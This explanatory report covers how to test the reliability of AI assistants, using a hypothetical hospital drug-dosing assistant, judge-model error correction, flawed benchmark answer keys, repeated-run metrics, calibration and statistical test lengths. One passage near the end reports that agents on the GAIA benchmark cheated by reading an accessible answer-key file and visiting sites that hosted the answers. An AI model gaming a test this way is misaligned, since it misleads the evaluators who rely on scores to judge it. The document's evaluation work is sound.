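Ghafouri compared the cheap ones on the same errors. The experiment began with correct records of agents doing clinical tasks in a simulated hospital database, and Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies. The table gives the share that each oracle caught, for four of the eight kinds of error and overall:

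| Planted error | Answer-key grader | Rule-based program | Majority of six judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader missed every skipped laboratory check because the agent's final order was the same with or without the check. If a step matters, the requirement has to specify the step as well as the result. The program and the judge models together caught 97% of the errors without using the answer key, so testers have good reason to combine oracles that miss different errors.

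Programs can score answers to medical questions well if somebody can reduce the criteria to rules. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two cancer specialists agreed with a rule-based scorer on 228 of 245 verdicts, or 93%. They agreed with each other on 22 of the 25 answers that both reviewed.

### How far judge models agree with experts

Several studies report that judge models agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers about health records, although the physicians agreed only moderately among themselves. A majority is easier to match than one doctor, because voting removes individual errors. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement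 on answers to patients' questions about surgery, and attributes such results to clearly defined criteria. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did.

The results are worse for safety. Both judge models in *IndoNutriQA* came close to human agreement on whether answers were factual and complete, but rated the answers' safety well above the experts' consensus. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, judges caught between 77% and 85% of the chatbot replies that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. A judge can also be too cautious. The judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency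 prompting* (2026) caught all seven unsafe answers in a test set, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a judge model. They used German clinical texts and, for each type of evaluation, a judge that had matched the experts well. The judge gave a different rating from the experts in 57.2% of cases and picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. It missed about 10% of major or critical errors. Experts chose the discharge summary written by a person in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge did so in only 66.3%. A hospital that used such a judge to compare its assistant with its staff would overrate the assistant.

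A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. When Ghafouri showed judge models only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell these from the faulty ones. When the judges saw the full record, including the database's responses, they flagged only 6% of the correct records, and they flagged faulty records 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. Medical training did not help, as MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

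The studies by Ghafouri and by Pakull and colleagues covered only models that anyone can download. The best commercial models may be better judges, but European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies, so some hospitals may have to use a judge they can run themselves.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Percentage agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 answers, a judge that approves every answer will agree with the experts 99.9% of the time. The hospital needs to know what share of failures the judge catches and what share of good answers it wrongly flags.

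Suppose that 0.1% of the assistant's answers are failures, and that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. Over 50 days, or 100,000 answers, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 2.1% of answers, and only about 4% of those flags are correct. If the hospital counted every flag as a failure, it would conclude that the assistant's failure rate was about ten times the 0.2% limit, when the assistant had met the limit.

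Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. They write it for accuracy. For failures it becomes

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

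The correction works here because the example gives the judge's exact error rates. In practice the hospital has to estimate them from answers that people have also marked. Suppose pharmacists mark 1,000 answers as good, and the judge flagged 20 of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%, and the corrected failure rate between zero and about 0.9%. That range is too wide to show whether the assistant meets a 0.2% limit. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, which should be reported with any corrected rate.

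The judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that the same judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. So if the hospital replaces its assistant's model, it also has to check the judge again.

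When failures are rare, it is better to use the judge as a filter. Pharmacists in the example could read all 2,088 flagged answers, about 42 a day, and confirm the 90 failures. Dividing 90 by 0.90, the share of failures the judge catches, gives the correct total of 100. The hospital would no longer need to know the false-alarm rate, but it would still need to know the share caught. It could estimate that share by planting known errors, as Ghafouri did, provided they resemble the assistant's real ones.

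### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys can contain mistakes because people write them, even if they seem safer than judge models. τ-bench is a widely used test in which an agent handles customers' requests for an airline or a shop. Rabanser and colleagues report that an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

In one task, a customer complained about a delayed flight but didn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Another answer key accepted only one order of steps when several were valid. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request to pay with "the credit card" from a customer who had two.

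In a separate audit of the same 50 tasks, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026) found flaws in 25. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so the number of errors found depends somewhat on the auditor. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise may come from their method, since they began with tasks that almost every agent failed.

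Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks instead of removing them, and the ranking of the three models they tested changed:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original scores were close, and each was an average of only three runs, so the original ranking was uncertain. But a buyer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong model for the job.

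The invented hospital uses its drug list as the answer key. If the list were wrong for 1% of the test questions, an assistant that always gave the medically correct answer would appear to fail on 1% of them, five times the 0.2% limit. Pharmacists should therefore check every apparent failure against an independent source before counting it. They should also check a sample of the answers that passed, because an assistant that copies a wrong entry from the list will be marked correct.

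## Measuring reliability

The invented hospital's reliability requirement allows 2 failures in 1,000 answers. Its testers could ask the assistant a representative sample of questions once each and compare the failure rate with the limit. To learn more than the overall failure rate, they have to repeat each question to see whether the same ones fail on another day, and reword it to see whether it fails only in one wording. They also have to disturb the assistant's tools to see what it does when, for example, the drug list responds slowly, and ask the model how confident it is to see whether it gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong.

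### Repeating each task

Suppose two suppliers each offer the hospital an assistant that succeeds on 90% of attempts. The first succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task. The second always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. If testers run each task once, both assistants score about 90%.

Repeated runs separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* traces to the original release of the customer-service test τ-bench, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

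pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and testers average the results over all tasks. With eight attempts, the two assistants look like this:

| | 90% on every task | Perfect on 90% of tasks, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 0.9^8 ≈ 43% | 90% |

Pass@k is useful when something can identify a successful attempt. A programmer with an automatic check can let an agent try eight times and keep a version that passes. A nurse with eight different answers about a dose has no such check, so pass^k is closer to what she needs. The hospital would probably prefer an assistant that always fails the same tasks to one that could fail at any task, because testers can find those tasks and send them to a pharmacist.

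Testers don't know p, so they estimate these figures from runs. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. This method needs at least k runs of each task. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine office tasks. The best was GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, with a pass^5 of 52%. Toloka is a data vendor and keeps its test cases private, so outsiders can't check them for grading errors like those auditors found in τ-bench.

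Rabanser and colleagues use a different summary of repeated runs, which they call outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. In the example above, the first assistant scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores 1. With five runs, a task that succeeds four times scores 0.36 and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An early preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every split, however lopsided, and the published version corrects it.

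Testing an agent with only a few runs inflates its score, because runs sometimes agree by chance. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but on average it would score 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Outcome consistency also has to be read alongside accuracy, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test in which agents browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, lists 15 agents. The least accurate answered only 12.9% of questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84.

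Two runs can produce the same result and still differ in important ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions an agent takes in each run, the order of those actions, and the time and money it uses. The invented assistant might check a patient's kidney test before drafting a dose on Monday but after drafting it on Tuesday. Both drafts could be correct, but an auditor who expects the check to come first would accept only Monday's record. Across the models, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order.

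### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Some of this variation remains even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab rejects engineers' common explanation that this order changes because the parallel processors inside a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. Its researchers, led by Horace He, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result every time.

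The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone on the server, one processor can compute a + b while a second computes c + d, and the software then adds the two results. When other requests keep both processors busy, a single processor adds all four numbers in sequence. The order can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

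Once a tiny difference changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too, which can alter test results. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores.

Fixing the order removes the variation, but the software then can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In the Thinking Machines test, the time to produce 1,000 texts rose 61.5%, from 26 seconds to 42, nearly twice the slowdown LMSYS reported for SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with the usual fix. They avoid much of this loss by padding every batch to the same size during text generation, which keeps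 the order of additions constant while using the faster arithmetic. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than the usual fix.

*EigenAI* (2026) reports much lower overhead, an increase of about 1.8% in response time, using arithmetic routines written for one fixed combination of hardware and software. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model cannot control that combination. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also no longer holds if the hardware or software version changes.

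Even where the fix is easy to apply, it covers only identical requests. The invented assistant would have perfect outcome consistency, but a nurse who added a comma would be sending a different request and could get a different answer. Repeatability is most useful after an incident, when engineers want to replay the request that went wrong. Testers should leave the variation in place if users will encounter it, because otherwise they will measure a more consistent system than the one the hospital runs.

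### Rewording the request

Nobody on a ward phrases questions the way a test designer does. To see how much phrasing matters, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They then calculated

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the 15 agents score between 0.76 and 0.96 when averaged over both benchmarks.

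The ratio compares totals, so it can hide changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail 50 tasks it had passed and pass 50 it had failed, the agent still scores 1 although 100 results have changed. A hospital should also count how many answers change from right to wrong.

Testers need to check the rewordings too. One example in the study is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording meant to be equivalent mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. An agent could do better on this version without being robust. Conversely, a rewording that drops a necessary detail would make a good agent look fragile. For the invented hospital, pharmacists could collect real variants from the logs, such as ward abbreviations and misspelt drug names, and confirm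 that each means the same as the original question.

### Disturbing the tools

An agent depends on software that sometimes fails. Rabanser and colleagues simulated timeouts, server errors, refused connections and incomplete replies, starting a fault in 20% of tool calls. In a separate test, they kept the tools working but changed the format of their data. For example, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. In both tests, they again divided accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy.

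Most agents scored close to 1 on both measures, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models cope well with technical faults but remain sensitive to wording. Their fault test was milder than the figure of 20% suggests, however. In their published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The probability that an agent sees the fault at all is therefore

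0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021,

or about one call in 50. An agent that couldn't handle errors would still finish many tasks under these conditions. The authors do acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

The hospital could run a harsher test by cutting off the assistant's access to the drug list for an hour and asking it about doses. The correct response is to refuse, so testers have to score the test by counting the doses the assistant gives anyway, not the tasks it completes.

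### Asking how confident the model is

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. There are more sophisticated ways to estimate confidence, but many need access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its observed rate of success. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and calculate

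calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An error of 0 is perfect. But a model can achieve this by giving its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Discrimination measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 0.5.

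The Brier score takes both properties into account:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose that three assistants each get 860 of 1,000 questions right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.140 |
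| 86% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| 99% for 800 answers (792 right) and 34% for 200 (68 right) | 0 | 0.93 | 0.053 |

Only the third assistant helps the hospital divide the work. Pharmacists could answer the 200 doubtful questions themselves, leaving 8 wrong answers among the other 800. With either of the other two assistants, they would have to check all 1,000 answers or accept 140 wrong ones.

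Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after the task was over, which is too late to stop an action such as cancelling a booking. The hospital would have to ask before an order takes effect and check how accurate the ratings are at that point, because they may be less accurate than ratings given afterwards.

### What the study of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues combined these steps in a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which an earlier audit had found no errors. Their protocol was to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

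The study uses twelve metrics. Four measure consistency (of outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and resource use), three measure robustness (to tool faults, changed formats and rewording) and three measure predictability (calibration, discrimination and the Brier score). The last two measure safety in a narrow sense, which covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as by charging the wrong amount, and how severe the violations are. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and one minus the Brier score. All published scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

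Accuracy rose quickly over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, where agents have far more ways to go wrong. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. They had become better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not at predicting which tasks they would fail.

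GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku show the pattern on the airline tasks. Their scores come from the Princeton tracker's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its matching pages for the other two models.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
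| Calibration (1 − error) | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

These figures fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in the 78 attempts that three runs would give, and no whole number of successes in the 130 attempts from five runs gives that percentage. With three runs, the consistency scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. The first and last models therefore differ by only two tasks, which is too few to establish a trend. Rule-breaking fell much more, from about two-thirds of Claude 3 Haiku's attempts to about one in 16 of GPT-5.5's.

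GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent on open-ended work. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, its overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. A hospital can't assume that a reliability score from one kind of task applies to another.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each. They used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules, and its judgements may be wrong. Their choice of metrics was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Providers don't let customers set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those models ran at their default settings, so part of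 their inconsistency may come from random sampling.

The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answer key was in a file the agents could access, some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and several agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The final version prevents this. In late November 2026 the tracker still had no results for models newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May, so it couldn't show whether later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still fit the pattern.

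### Does reliability follow from capability?

Measuring reliability separately might be a waste of effort if models keep getting more capable, because a model that answered every question correctly would also be perfectly consistent and could accurately report full certainty every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model but deny that it applies to current ones. Two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. If a model always fails on the same tasks, engineers can investigate those tasks and avoid using the model for them in the meantime, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. A model with high benchmark accuracy can also become much less accurate when users phrase their requests differently.

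In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, and they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. At 2,000 answers a day, the hypothetical assistant would make two mistakes a day at 99.9% accuracy and one every 50 days at 99.999%, which would still be too often if each mistake could kill someone.

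The tracker's own numbers give the objection more support than this reply suggests. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. For GAIA alone it is 0.76. The correlation varies a great deal between metrics:

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy, both benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
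| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |

Part of the high overall figure comes from the formulas themselves. If an agent always claims to be certain, its Brier score equals its error rate, so one minus its Brier score equals its accuracy. Its calibration score also equals its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence among agents on τ-bench, so many of them would have scored higher on both measures just by solving more tasks. It is therefore too strong for the paper to describe these two metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

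The raw scores also make it hard to compare progress in accuracy with progress in reliability. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least reliable agent already scored more than two-thirds of the maximum, so reliability had less room to rise than accuracy.

The objection is right about calibration, which has mostly risen with accuracy. It is much weaker for outcome consistency and discrimination, the properties that would let a hospital predict which answers need checking. With only 15 agents, the correlation of 0.43 is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. A buyer who knows that a model is more accurate than its predecessor still has to measure whether it is more consistent. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) accordingly asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement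 of testing rather than an optional setting.

### Hallucination as a reliability failure

Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, but the chatbot gave no sign that it might be wrong. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

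A hallucination like this is a reliability failure in the ordinary sense, because the output breaks a requirement to be true or to match a source. An output can meet one of these requirements but not the other. For example, the hypothetical assistant might give a correct dose that isn't in the drug list, or accurately copy a wrong dose from it. The hospital has to decide which of these to count before it can measure a rate.

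*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of development. During initial training, a model learns patterns from a huge collection of text, but an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the birthday appears only once in that text, the model has little basis for telling the true date from other plausible ones. Later, developers tune and compare models using tests that reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses ranks above an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

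Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and the test designer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer should then be t/(1 − t), because the expected score from answering,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, and for 99% it is 99 points. The hospital could use a low penalty for questions about stock and a high one for doses. Changing the scoring doesn't give a model any new knowledge, but it stops testers from preferring the model that bluffs.

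Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because testers divide by different totals. Suppose the invented assistant receives 1,000 questions, declines 100, and makes something up in 27 of the 900 it answers, with the rest correct. Its supplier could quote a hallucination rate of 2.7% of all questions or 3% of answers. The supplier could also use some testers' measure, which divides by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. That rate is 27 out of 127, or 21%.

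The choice of test oracle makes just as much difference. One of Rabanser and colleagues' rules for GAIA forbids agents to state false information as fact. The judge model found violations of any kind in only about 2% of the worst agent's attempts, yet even the most accurate agent got more than a fifth of the answers wrong. Some agents may have admitted that they had no answer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The judge model received a record of the agent's work but not the answer key, so it could not reliably recognise plausible falsehoods.

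Asking the same question repeatedly can expose some of these falsehoods without an answer key. If the hypothetical assistant gives three different maximum doses for the same drug and patient in five runs, at least two of the doses are wrong. This check will miss a falsehood that the assistant repeats in every run.

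## How many tests a reliability claim needs

The invented hospital wants 95% confidence that its assistant fails on at most 2 answers in 1,000. Suppose testers ask 100 questions and every answer is right. An assistant that failed on 2% of questions, ten times the limit, would still get all 100 right about 13% of the time. The testers need a larger sample, and the lower the failure rate they want to claim, the larger it must be.

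### The rule of three

If an assistant fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, testers rule out every value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

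p ≈ 3/n.

For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the probability that the assistant gets through a day of 2,000 questions without a failure:

| Failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Probability of a day without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 82% |
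| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 | 99.8% |

Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would have at least one failure on about 18% of days. It would need a rate of about 1 in 14 million to have a 95% chance of going a full year without a failure, and establishing that rate would take 43 million tests with no failures.

The hospital's reliability requirement is less strict and needs 1,500 clean answers. Its safety requirement, at most 1 dangerous draft in 10,000 with 99% confidence, needs 46,000 clean drafts. Doctors request only 100 drafts a day, so collecting these from real use would take 15 months. If no pharmacist checked the drafts, the limit would be 1 in 200,000, and the hospital would need 920,000 clean drafts, or 25 years of use. Testers can generate drafts much faster from past cases, but somebody has to judge them. At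 two minutes each, 46,000 drafts would take a pharmacist more than 1,500 hours.

### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no failures is the shortest possible, but it rejects many good systems. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 answers, half the rate the hospital allows, has only a 22% chance of answering 1,500 questions without a mistake.

A longer test can allow some failures. With 10,000 questions, the hospital could accept up to 12 failures. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would average 20 failures and have 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The assistant that fails once in 1,000 would now pass about 79% of the time.

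Before they start, the testers have to choose the number of questions and how many failures to allow. If they repeat the 1,500-question test until they get a clean run, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Testers also can't fix each failure and continue the count of tests as if it hadn't happened. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each fault fixed. Neither program has any known faults at the end, but users of the second should expect it to fail again, from faults that nobody has found yet.

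### Safety-critical targets

Engineers who protect chemical plants and railways work with much lower failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits the probability of failure each time. For one that acts often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. IEC (2003) uses the same levels in IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries. The table combines them with the test lengths for 95% confidence that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from IEC 61508:

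| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 300 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 3,000 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 30,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 300,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 3 billion |

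These test lengths follow the rule of three, applied to the strictest rate in each band. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

The per-demand column is for functions that act no more than about once a year, so the per-hour column applies to the hospital's assistant, which writes 100 drafts a day. At that volume, the hospital's limit of 1 dangerous draft in 10,000 works out at about 4 × 10^−4 dangerous drafts per hour. Even if pharmacists catch 19 out of 20 of them, the remaining rate is 2 × 10^−5 per hour, twice the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because IEC wrote the levels for protective functions and not for tools that draft orders. Still, a supplier who used the per-demand column to advertise the assistant as "SIL 3" would badly mislead the hospital.

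Aviation has a stricter target. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show that the systems on large aircraft are safe. It defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among about 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

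Fleets fly for so long that even this target leaves some risk of a catastrophic failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the example of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. If one system on each aircraft just met the target, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in the fleet would be about 10%.

### Why testing cannot establish such rates

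In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

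Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, the first of which is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails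 on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A hospital that chose a dose by majority vote among three language models would face the same problem, particularly if the models were trained on much the same text.

Littlewood and Strigini made the case in terms of belief. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after running for a time t0 without failure, is

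t0 / (t0 + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only even odds of running another thousand without one. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see the system run that long without failing, or start with strong reasons to believe it is reliable.

A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence that the next will be reliable than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

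These arguments are weaker for a system that people use slowly but testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. The hospital's assistant is more like this system than a flight computer, because testers can put questions to it much faster than nurses do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They say the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the test oracle are trustworthy. They also deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, though one is often attributed to them.

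For language models, the test oracle is probably the tighter constraint. The hospital could afford 300,000 automated tests, but a judge model that missed even a few failures could make the assistant appear to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 when it didn't.

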